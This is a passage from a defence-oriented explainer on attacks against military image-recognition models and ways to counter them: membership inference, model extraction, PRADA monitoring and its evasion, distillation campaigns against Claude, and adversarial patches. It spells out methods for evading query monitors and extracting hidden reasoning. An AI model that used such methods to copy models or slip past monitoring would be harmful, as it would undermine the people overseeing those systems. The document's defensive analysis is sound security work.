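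Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this by experiment. The attacker trains many shadow models, which are surrogate models trained on similar data, half with the photograph and half without. For each one, the attacker notes the confidence p in the correct label and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out values close to 0 and 1, so that each group roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker then queries the target with the photograph and calculates:

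Λ = (likelihood of the target's φ on the "with" curve) ÷ (likelihood on the "without" curve)

Suppose shadow models trained with the enemy's unpublished maintenance photograph have an average φ of 4 (a confidence of 0.98), those trained without it average 1 (0.73), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target's φ is 3.5, Λ is about 20, meaning that this score is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set than if it was not. For an easy photograph, both curves might centre on 4, and the same score would give a Λ of 1. The attacker declares a match only when Λ passes a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

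Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. On their smaller image sets, each model took six minutes to train, or about a day for all 256. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified 8.4 percent of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 27.6 percent of those from the 100-class version, CIFAR-100. An older attack that used only the model's loss had an overall accuracy of 60 percent on CIFAR-10, but it was right about only 48 percent of the 1 percent of pictures it ranked as most likely to be training pictures. The team therefore argues that testers should report the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate instead of overall accuracy.

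### How far to believe a positive result

As with the message filter, precision depends on how common the true cases are. If π is the share of candidates that were members, then:

precision = π × detection rate ÷ [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose an attack correctly flags 10 percent of the photographs used to train a model and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those that weren't, and an enemy runs it on 100,000 photographs. If one in 1,000 was used in training, the attack flags 10 of those 100 and about 100 of the other 99,900, so only about 9 percent of the flagged photographs were used in training. If one in ten was used, it flags 1,000 of those 10,000 and 90 of the rest, and the share rises to about 92 percent. An enemy that already suspects the training photographs came from a particular maintenance shed is closer to the second case.

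A weak test also becomes stronger when the enemy has several photographs from the same source. If the enemy tests 30 pictures from one maintenance file, the chance that the test flags at least two as training data is about 82 percent if all 30 were in the training set and about 0.04 percent if none were. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for photographs of the same shed.

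Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that a real attacker would do worse than most published tests suggest. Earlier testers usually set the threshold for calling a record a member from the target's scores on known members and non-members, which an outsider lacks. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models alone, precision on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model averaged 91 percent if one candidate in ten was a member and 67 percent if one in 100 was, but it varied widely between target models.

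They also found that repeating the training greatly changed which records the attack flagged at very low false-alarm rates. An owner who runs the attack once and deletes the flagged photographs may therefore miss others that are just as exposed. Ranking photographs by Λ over several runs is more dependable.

### Explanations as a source of leaks

A recogniser's display might include a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the label, to help the operator decide whether to trust it. Such explanations give attackers something extra to work with. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use them and identified five routes by which an attacker can get an explanation:

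- The system returns it in answer to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker works it out from the model's ordinary answers, so switching the feature off doesn't help.
- The attacker steals or receives an explanation made for someone else.
- An insider takes it from training or debugging records.
- The owner publishes a simplified model that explains the original as a whole.

The evidence on membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data, is mixed. In one study, attackers used heat maps to choose which parts of a picture to alter, then measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. They identified 2.2 to 3.7 percent of the training pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A version without heat maps also did much better than older attacks, so the heat maps explain only part of the improvement. Another study used the distance from a record to the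 nearest one that would get a different answer from the model. On one set of credit records, it identified about 5 percent of the training records at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but in several other tests it did little better than guessing.

Explanations create a different risk for inversion because they can expose the picture the model is analysing as well as those it trained on. A heat map preserves some of the picture's layout, and researchers reconstructed images better from heat maps and a model's answers together than from the answers alone. If an intelligence officer removes a secret reconnaissance photograph from a report for a coalition partner but leaves the heat map in, the partner might recover part of the scene. Oksuz and colleagues also describe attacks on Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For the simplest kind of model, an attacker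 can recover the private input exactly from exact Shapley values.

Protecting the training data does not protect these live inputs. The owner should give an explanation the same classification as the picture it explains until testing shows that a lower one is safe. Disguising the confidence scores won't prevent this leak either, since attacks that used explanations still worked well in one test against a defence that altered only the scores. In another study, trimming, masking and adding noise to the explanations cut membership leaks by 46.5 to 95 percent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 percent. Those researchers did not show that the same changes stop inversion.

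### Coarser outputs, less overfitting and fewer duplicates

The simplest protection is to return less information. If the recogniser reports only "launcher", an attacker can't see whether its confidence was 0.97 or 0.73. Rounding the scores has a similar but weaker effect, and both measures also slow copying. A patient attacker can still alter a photograph repeatedly and see when the label changes. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that needed only labels and at most 500 queries to pick out some especially exposed records. Coarser outputs are useless once an enemy has captured a drone and can read the scores inside the model.

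Reducing overfitting protects the captured model too. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't help with new ones, and its unusual confidence about those examples is what membership inference detects. Developers can reduce overfitting by training on cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of each picture, randomly switching off parts of the model during training, and penalising large parameters. They can also use transfer learning, which means starting from a model trained on public pictures and fine-tuning it on the private ones. Jebreel and Sánchez measured the effect on CIFAR-10:

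| Training method | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Here, better protection came with better accuracy. On two other datasets, measures against overfitting lowered accuracy by one or two points when the team didn't use transfer learning. The loss ratio in the third column is a useful warning sign because an owner can calculate it without running an attack. But it is only a rough guide, since a model of shopping records had a ratio of 1.7 and the attack still found 4.5 percent of its members. Transfer learning also carries a security risk, since an enemy may have poisoned the public model or its data.

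A model can leak little about its training photographs on average but still reveal a lot about one of them. Carlini and colleagues note that unusual examples can affect a model far more than typical ones. The only picture of a launcher with its side panels off is such an example, so the owner should test pictures like it individually.

Duplicates increase exposure because each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction. In aerial photography, exact copies are less of a problem than near-copies, such as consecutive frames from one flight or several crops of one image. The owner should remove most of these and put all the pictures from each flight in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of the training pictures, and the loss ratio will look normal even if the model has overfitted.

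Replacing the real photographs with synthetic ones can still leak information about the originals. In dataset distillation, developers compress a large dataset into a small artificial one that trains a model about as well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, used such datasets to infer the design of the original model, built a close copy of it, and used the copy to infer which real records had been used. They also report recovering private samples, but they counted a sample as recovered if the original model assigned it to the right class, a kind of test that Ho and colleagues found unreliable. The stronger reason to classify a distilled dataset as highly as its source is that attackers may be able to infer which records were used to make it.

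### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these measures comes with a guarantee against a cleverer attack. Differential privacy does, because it puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the finished model. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results:

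Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A small ε (epsilon) means the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

In the usual method, the software calculates at each training step how each example would adjust the model's parameters, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit, sums the adjustments, and adds random noise. No single example can then change the model by more than the limit in that step, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

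The definition implies a limit on membership inference. If S is the set of models on which an attack would raise an alarm, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits detection to about 0.27 percent, and an ε of 3 limits it to about 2 percent. At an ε of 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula no longer rules out any detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. A model trained with that ε may still resist every known attack, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

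Mokhtari and colleagues write that differential privacy also provably prevents model inversion. This is true for what any single photograph contributes, but not for features that many photographs share. A recogniser must learn what launchers look like to find them, so no training method can hide their appearance from someone who has the model.

### When one secret appears in ten photographs

The guarantee covers one record, and a military secret seldom stays in one record. Suppose ten of the training photographs show the launcher with its panels off. To compare the real model with one trained without any of them, the owner has to remove the photographs one at a time and apply the limit at each step:

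Pr[with all ten] ≤ e^ε × Pr[with nine] ≤ e^2ε × Pr[with eight] ≤ … ≤ e^10ε × Pr[with none]

Leaving out δ, an ε of 1 sets the limit for one photograph at e^1, or about 2.7. For all ten, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which gives no practical protection. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows, from 0.00001 for one photograph to about 0.13 for ten.

The owner could restore the original limit of e^1 for the group by training with an ε of 0.1 per photograph, which requires far more noise. Alternatively, the owner could define a "record" as everything from one source, so that the software limits the combined influence of all ten photographs. The guarantee then covers whether that source contributed at all, which is what an enemy would want to know. This also takes more noise for the same amount of learning, and it works only if the owner knows which photographs belong together. A supplier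 who quotes an ε should also state what counts as one record.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Mokhtari and colleagues tested differential privacy on medical images, which are sensitive and look unlike the everyday pictures used in most research. The table gives some of their results for about 35,000 eye scans. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
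|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private scans only | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Public pictures first, then private scans | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

When the model is trained on public pictures first, an ε of 1 lowers its score by 14 points and an ε of 8 lowers it by about 3. The best published model without differential privacy scores 95.1, so the full loss from choosing a method compatible with differential privacy may be larger. Techniques that had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave inconsistent results on the medical images. Aerial photographs of camouflaged vehicles also look little like the pictures in CIFAR-10, so progress on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to them.

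That progress has been quick. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 1 and 88 percent at an ε of 4, where the previous best was 78 percent. The method protects the pictures but not the labels. This may not matter to a hospital, but the vehicle recogniser's labels could reveal that its owner can tell two launcher variants apart. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in privacy proofs are notoriously easy to make, so the owner should have an independent specialist check any new method. The same trade-off appears in language models. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) showed no detectable memorisation of its training text, but was less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

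The vehicle recogniser has only a thousand secret photographs, far fewer than the number of eye scans. Hiding one photograph takes as much noise in a small collection as in a large one, so the noise would obscure more of what the model could learn. Before using differential privacy, the owner should train a version without the secret photographs and measure how many more launchers it misses. If the difference is small, leaving the photographs out reduces accuracy less than differential privacy would, and it protects the source no matter how many of the photographs came from it.

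## Protecting a model from being copied

Leaving secret photographs out of the vehicle recogniser's training data protects their source, but an enemy may still want the recogniser itself. The enemy can copy it through model extraction, which means querying the model and training a surrogate on its answers. The enemy can also capture the equipment that runs the model and read the parameters.

A copy lets the enemy's own drones find launchers without years spent collecting and labelling photographs. The enemy can also test thousands of paint patterns against the copy on its own computers, where the recogniser's owner won't see the attempts. Some patterns that fool the copy won't fool the original, but the enemy needs only a few good candidates to try in the field.

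A copy of the headquarters assistant would be less useful, because most of the assistant's value is in the documents it retrieves. Anyone who could send the assistant thousands of questions would learn more from its answers than from a model trained on them.

### Asking, recording and training

Research on model extraction largely began with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied models on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, through the interfaces that customers used for ordinary queries. In the simplest models they attacked, the confidence score p obeys:

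log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chooses the inputs, x, and wants to find the parameters, w and b. Each answer gives one equation. A model with 20 inputs has 21 parameters, so 21 suitable queries are enough to calculate them exactly. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to locate the decision boundary by trial and error, which takes up to 100 times as many queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

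An image recogniser can have millions of parameters arranged in layers, so attackers usually settle for an approximation. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe the usual process as a loop:

1. The attacker gathers some realistic pictures and sends them to the target model.
2. The attacker records the target's answers.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on the pictures and answers.
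4. The attacker uses the surrogate to design new pictures, sends those to the target, and repeats the process until the copy is good enough or the queries run out.

Juuti and colleagues copied a model that recognizes handwritten digits. They started with ten real pictures of each digit and sent the model about 100,000 artificial ones. The copy agreed with the original on 97.9 percent of test pictures. It learned more per query from real pictures than from artificial ones. This would help a military attacker, who can photograph its own launchers from every angle.

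### How query monitoring works

The same team designed PRADA, a detector that checks each account's queries for signs of this loop. For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's artificial pictures are often earlier pictures altered by a fixed amount, so their distances bunch around a few values. Once an account has sent about 100 queries, PRADA starts testing how well the distances fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a threshold that the owner has set based on a period of normal use.

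On the digit model, PRADA caught the two fastest attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to catch an older attack, which also copied the model more slowly. A model that reads traffic signs was harder to protect. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, PRADA missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms when the pictures were successive views of one sign from an approaching car. A drone circling a parked truck produces the same kind of sequence, so the recogniser's owner would need to test PRADA on real flight footage before relying on it.

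An attacker can also use ordinary photographs instead of artificial pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is poor at detecting these attacks, even when the photographs show unrelated things. PRADA can also miss artificial pictures. In *ES Attack* (2020), it flagged none of 300,000 pictures generated by a newer method, and it responded too slowly for a commercial service.

Juuti and colleagues identified two further weaknesses themselves. An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal, though this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as real ones. An attacker with enough accounts can also split the queries among them, because PRADA checks each account separately.

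### The Thales and Karlsruhe study

In May 2026, researchers from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a test of these weaknesses at a military communications conference in Bath. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, sent 2,500 attack queries to a digit classifier that PRADA was protecting. They summarised PRADA's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

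F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Scenario | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 accounts, each monitored separately | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 accounts, monitored as one | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Monitored as one, with ordinary traffic mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With one account, the F1 score was 63.2 percent. When the team spread the attack over 400 accounts, each sent only about six queries, too few for PRADA to start testing. Pooling the accounts made the attack detectable again. The attackers then mixed their queries with ordinary traffic, and the F1 score fell to 2.0 percent.

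The recall of 99.3 percent in the last scenario is not reassuring, since a detector that flagged every query would have a recall of 100 percent. PRADA correctly flagged about 2,480 attack queries, but a precision of 1 percent means 99 false alarms for each true one, or about 246,000 in total. Reviewing the false alarms at one minute each would take an analyst about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Automatically blocking every flagged account would also shut out legitimate users.

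F1 also doesn't measure how many queries the attacker gets answered before the first alarm, which the owner needs to know. A recall of 46.2 percent would be enough for a single account if the first alarm came early and the owner closed the account. In the diluted attack, even an early alarm is useless because the owner has no reason to believe it.

The study supports only a narrow conclusion because it tested one defence, from 2018, on handwritten digits, a toy dataset that even small models classify almost perfectly. Schwarzer and colleagues showed that an attacker could avoid useful detection, but not that the attacker obtained a good model, because they did not report the copies' accuracy. Recall was much higher for 400 pooled accounts than for one account sending the same number of attack queries, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on the set-up.

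Schwarzer and colleagues also describe PRADA as checking the time between queries. The original design checks how different the pictures are, so an attacker could not evade it just by sending queries slowly. An owner choosing a monitoring product should ask whether it measures the timing of queries or the differences between pictures.

### Copying of commercial models

Commercial AI companies have reported similar tactics on a much larger scale. They usually call this distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

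In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Attackers therefore spread requests across accounts and dilute them with other traffic in practice as well as in laboratory studies.

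In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The Thales team's attackers sent about six each, so the Alibaba accounts would have been much easier to notice individually. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

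Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and information from other companies. These clues link accounts to one another, which testing each account's queries separately can't do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers, and saw no direct attacks on its models by the state hacking groups it tracked during 2025.

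In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also accused six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that the companies spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. OpenAI had told Congress in February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were disguising their origin, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

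Beijing rejects the US claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and objects instead to the false identities, stolen payment details and lack of permission, which Tian's argument doesn't address. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and has used the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures.

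This evidence is more useful on how attackers get access than on what they gain. The companies count exchanges, which doesn't show how closely the resulting model matches the original. The accused laboratories also apparently wanted general skills such as programming and reasoning, whereas an enemy who wants to test camouflage in advance needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original recogniser, and that may take a different number of queries.

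Copying a model can also expose the secrets of uninvolved people. Anthropic says that DeepSeek silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and used the answers for training. One customer was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the forwarded requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. A force that uses a commercial model should therefore check which companies receive its requests.

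### Rate limits and vetted identities

Limiting the number of queries per person works best when people can't easily invent new identities. Commercial providers accept strangers and want signing up to be easy. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) called the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse a mixed success, and noted that they must balance prevention against easy access. A military network can tie each account to a vetted person, so an attacker who wants 400 accounts has to steal them or recruit their owners.

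Suppose the recogniser's owner allows each analyst 50 queries a day. An attack with 100,000 queries would take one account about five and a half years, but 100 stolen accounts could finish it in 20 days. The owner should also limit each unit's total queries and investigate sudden increases across the network. A cap on total traffic also makes dilution harder, because every ordinary query that hides an attack query uses up part of the allowance.

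These limits suit a service where analysts submit single pictures, but not live video, because one drone that sends a frame every second makes 3,600 queries an hour. For video, the owner could accept footage only from approved flights.

### Less detailed or altered answers

Withholding detail gives less protection than it might seem to. *ES Attack* measured the accuracy of copies when the target returned full confidence scores, rounded scores, or scores for only the most likely labels:

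| Pictures | Full scores | Rounded scores | Top labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding made almost no difference on three of the four sets. Returning only the top labels lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10, but by much less or not at all on the other sets. The copies of the digit model improved when the attacker received less information, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

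Juuti and colleagues likewise found that hiding the scores hardly affected how often a copy agreed with the original, but it made the copy less useful for designing deceptive pictures. A military owner therefore still has a good reason to hide the scores. The owner would first have to check that operators can work without them, since an object identified as a truck with a score of 0.51 deserves a closer look than one with a score of 0.99.

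Language-model companies show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and attackers keep looking for ways around this. Anthropic describes one laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's full reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

A more aggressive defence is to give suspected attackers altered answers, so that their copies learn the wrong things. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtle changes, and Google says its real-time defences can make a copy perform worse. *D-ADD* points out that small changes to the model's confidence scores are not enough, because an attacker can ignore the scores and keep the top label. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely label instead.

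Altering the model's answers whenever an alarm flags a possible copying attempt would be dangerous on a military network. If the alarm has a precision of 1 percent, 99 of every 100 altered answers go to legitimate users, one of whom may be deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or an ambulance. The model's owner knows who holds each account, so it is safer to suspend a flagged account and telephone its holder.

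### Watermarks and what the queries reveal

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone has copied a model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret test pictures, and later shows those pictures to a suspect model. If the suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. A company can use this as evidence in court, but a watermark does not stop an enemy from using the copy, and the owner will rarely get to query an enemy's model.

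Watermarks could be more useful for tracing a leak. If the owner gives each contractor and ally a version with different secret answers, a recogniser recovered from an enemy drone might show whose version the enemy obtained. This works best when the enemy has stolen the parameters directly. A surrogate trained on the model's ordinary answers may not have the watermark, so the owner should test whether the watermark survives such training.

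Another approach is to assess what an attacker could learn from all the queries together, whoever sent them. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend research on this but did not test it. They mention one existing method, FDINet, which checks the model's internal values for signs of coordinated attacks. They caution that such methods are often hard to transfer from one model to another. Anthropic looks for large numbers of near-identical requests that target the same narrow skill.

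A military owner can also check whether users' queries fit their duties. A supply officer who submits 40 pictures of the same launcher under slightly different camouflage nets should attract attention, even if the pictures pass every statistical test. An attacker who has stolen an image analyst's account would be harder to spot, because the analyst might have a good reason to submit the same pictures.

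### When the enemy captures the equipment

Limits on network queries do not apply to a drone that the enemy has captured. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, warn that organisations risk fragmented defences if they don't consider network services and field devices together. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that field devices have limited resources, which restricts the defences they can run.

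Encrypting the parameters, also called weights, protects them while the drone is switched off. The processor has to decrypt them to run the model, so an enemy who recovers a working drone may be able to read them from its memory. Encryption also achieves little if the key is stored unprotected on the same circuit board.

Protected hardware addresses both problems. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden from the rest of the device. Juuti and colleagues assume that it protects a model on a drone as well as a locked server room would, but they also cite a study in which researchers inferred details of a model inside Intel's version of this hardware. The researchers used a side channel, which is information that leaks through a device's physical behaviour. The owner should assume that a well-funded laboratory with several captured drones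 will eventually learn something about the model.

Even if the hardware hides the parameters, a captured drone will label whatever its camera sees, so the enemy can show it thousands of pictures and train a surrogate on the labels. Query monitoring has an advantage here that it lacks on a network, because every query passes through the same device and the enemy can't open new accounts. PRADA's designers estimate that it needs between 1 and 30 megabytes of memory for each user. The drone could stop answering after an alarm, but a false alarm in flight would leave the operator without a recogniser, so the owner might enable this response only outside approved missions. An enemy with several captured drones could still divide the queries among them.

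The drone can also erase its secrets when it crashes, loses contact or detects that someone is opening it. Deleting the encryption key is faster than overwriting the whole model and has the same effect, provided that no readable copy remains in memory. If a few minutes without contact trigger erasure, however, an enemy can disable the recogniser on every drone in the area by jamming their radio links.

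Erasure delays the loss of the model but doesn't rule it out, because one failure is enough to expose the model on every drone that carries it. If each sortie has a 1 in 50 risk of losing a readable drone without erasure, the chance of losing at least one over 100 sorties is about 87 percent. Erasure that works nine times out of ten cuts that chance to about 18 percent, but it rises to about 63 percent over 500 sorties.

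An enemy may also get the software without capturing a drone. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group learned the product's architecture, its hardware parts, which suppliers it depends on, and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group obtained a trained model. Protecting the drone's hardware would not have prevented this theft, so suppliers need to protect their development files as carefully as the force protects its drones.

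The most reliable protection is to keep the most sensitive model off equipment that the enemy can capture. The drone could carry a simpler model trained on public photographs and send any pictures it classifies with low confidence to a better model at base. The simpler model should not be trained on the better model's answers, since that would make it a partial copy. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the drone would have only the simpler model. Before choosing this arrangement, the owner should measure how many launchers the simpler model misses on its own.

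## Judging whether a military system can be deceived

An enemy who has copied the vehicle recogniser, or recovered it from a crashed drone, can use it to design disguises for its launchers. Such evasion attacks can work very well in the laboratory, even with just a few stickers. Field results are more mixed and depend on the drone's height, the attacker's knowledge and the software around the model.

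### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible recogniser multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "launcher" and a negative score means "truck". To hide a launcher, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, all by the same amount, d. Each change lowers the score, and the total fall is:

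d × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs, and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. This could lower a launcher's score from 1.5 to −1.5, and the confidence from about 0.82 to about 0.18. Few people would notice the change to the picture, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

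Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the score typically changes by only about 0.03. A recogniser can therefore pass every test with grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker. For this reason, *White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian research into defence, does not accept tests under normal conditions as evidence of how a model behaves against an adversary.

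Real recognisers are nonlinear, but they respond roughly linearly to small changes in an image. An attacker with white-box access calculates how strongly each pixel affects the loss and uses those values in place of the weights.

An enemy on the ground can change only the pixels in a drone's picture that show surfaces it can paint or cover. If a painted panel fills 300 of the 10,000 pixels, each of those 300 has to change by 1, from black to white or the reverse, to move the score by 3. Physical patterns therefore tend to be bold, and they cover fewer pixels as the drone climbs.

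### Deceptions that transfer

An attack transfers when an input designed to fool a surrogate also fools the original. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the target. They trained a small model on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73 percent of clean pictures correctly, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge. The attacker had to train a surrogate in every case except the white-box one.

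| What the attacker knew | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker with full knowledge did ten points better than one with none, but even the attacker with none made the model useless. The team suspects this is because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that anyone can train a close surrogate. They advise the Pentagon to protect parameters and training data first, although in this test knowing only the training data helped an attacker no more than knowing only the design.

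Attacks transfer much less reliably to finished products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four models of car without knowing what software the cars used. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. But an attack could succeed every time against certain functions of certain cars.

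A leak therefore helps an attacker most when the target differs from anything public. If the vehicle recogniser's developers started from a well-known model and public photographs, an attacker without leaked information may already be able to build a surrogate close to it. A stolen copy saves the attacker a lot of guesswork when the developers used an unusual design and secret data.

### RAND's field test

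The RAND team also tested an attack outdoors. They designed printed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, which are models that find and label objects. They put the patches on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and drove the Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres).

When the team pasted the patches into pictures digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. When the patches were on the real Jeep and the camera was about 100 feet up, detectors mistook one vehicle for two. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Surveillance aircraft may be many kilometres away, and the team estimates an enemy would need patches the size of football fields to fool their detectors.

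Video makes hiding a vehicle harder still. At 30 frames per second, a patch that fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames would still leave the vehicle detected every 3.3 seconds on average, which RAND considers enough to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But a patch looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

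The team had less success with radar than with cameras. They simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. The detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining it on such images brought the score back to 56. The reflectors would also show up as bright spots and draw closer inspection.

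Simple methods work better than sophisticated ones against models that analyze intercepted speech. One model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. A well-known adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed for a different speech task, but an enemy who can disrupt the model with static or a lower sampling rate has little reason to use a more complicated method.

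RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose a smaller risk to the US military than academic research implies. The study did not examine decoys, which are meant to make a model detect something that isn't there, or attackers who break into the network and alter images directly. It also dates from about 2022, before cheap drones with onboard recognition became as common as they are now.

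### Newer tests at shorter range

Later research suggests patches can work from greater heights than RAND found. For *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used a building about 40 metres high and a drone at about 60 metres to film cars with printed patches. They too had full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the detector's average confidence with a patch divided by its average confidence without one, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of trials.

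| Height | Patch | Conditions | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | On the roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343, 0.286 |
| 40 m | On the roof | Parked, sun | 0.251, 0.285 |
| 40 m | On the roof | Parked, shade | 0.255, 0.197 |
| 40 m | Around the car | Parked, sun | 0.429, 0.748 |
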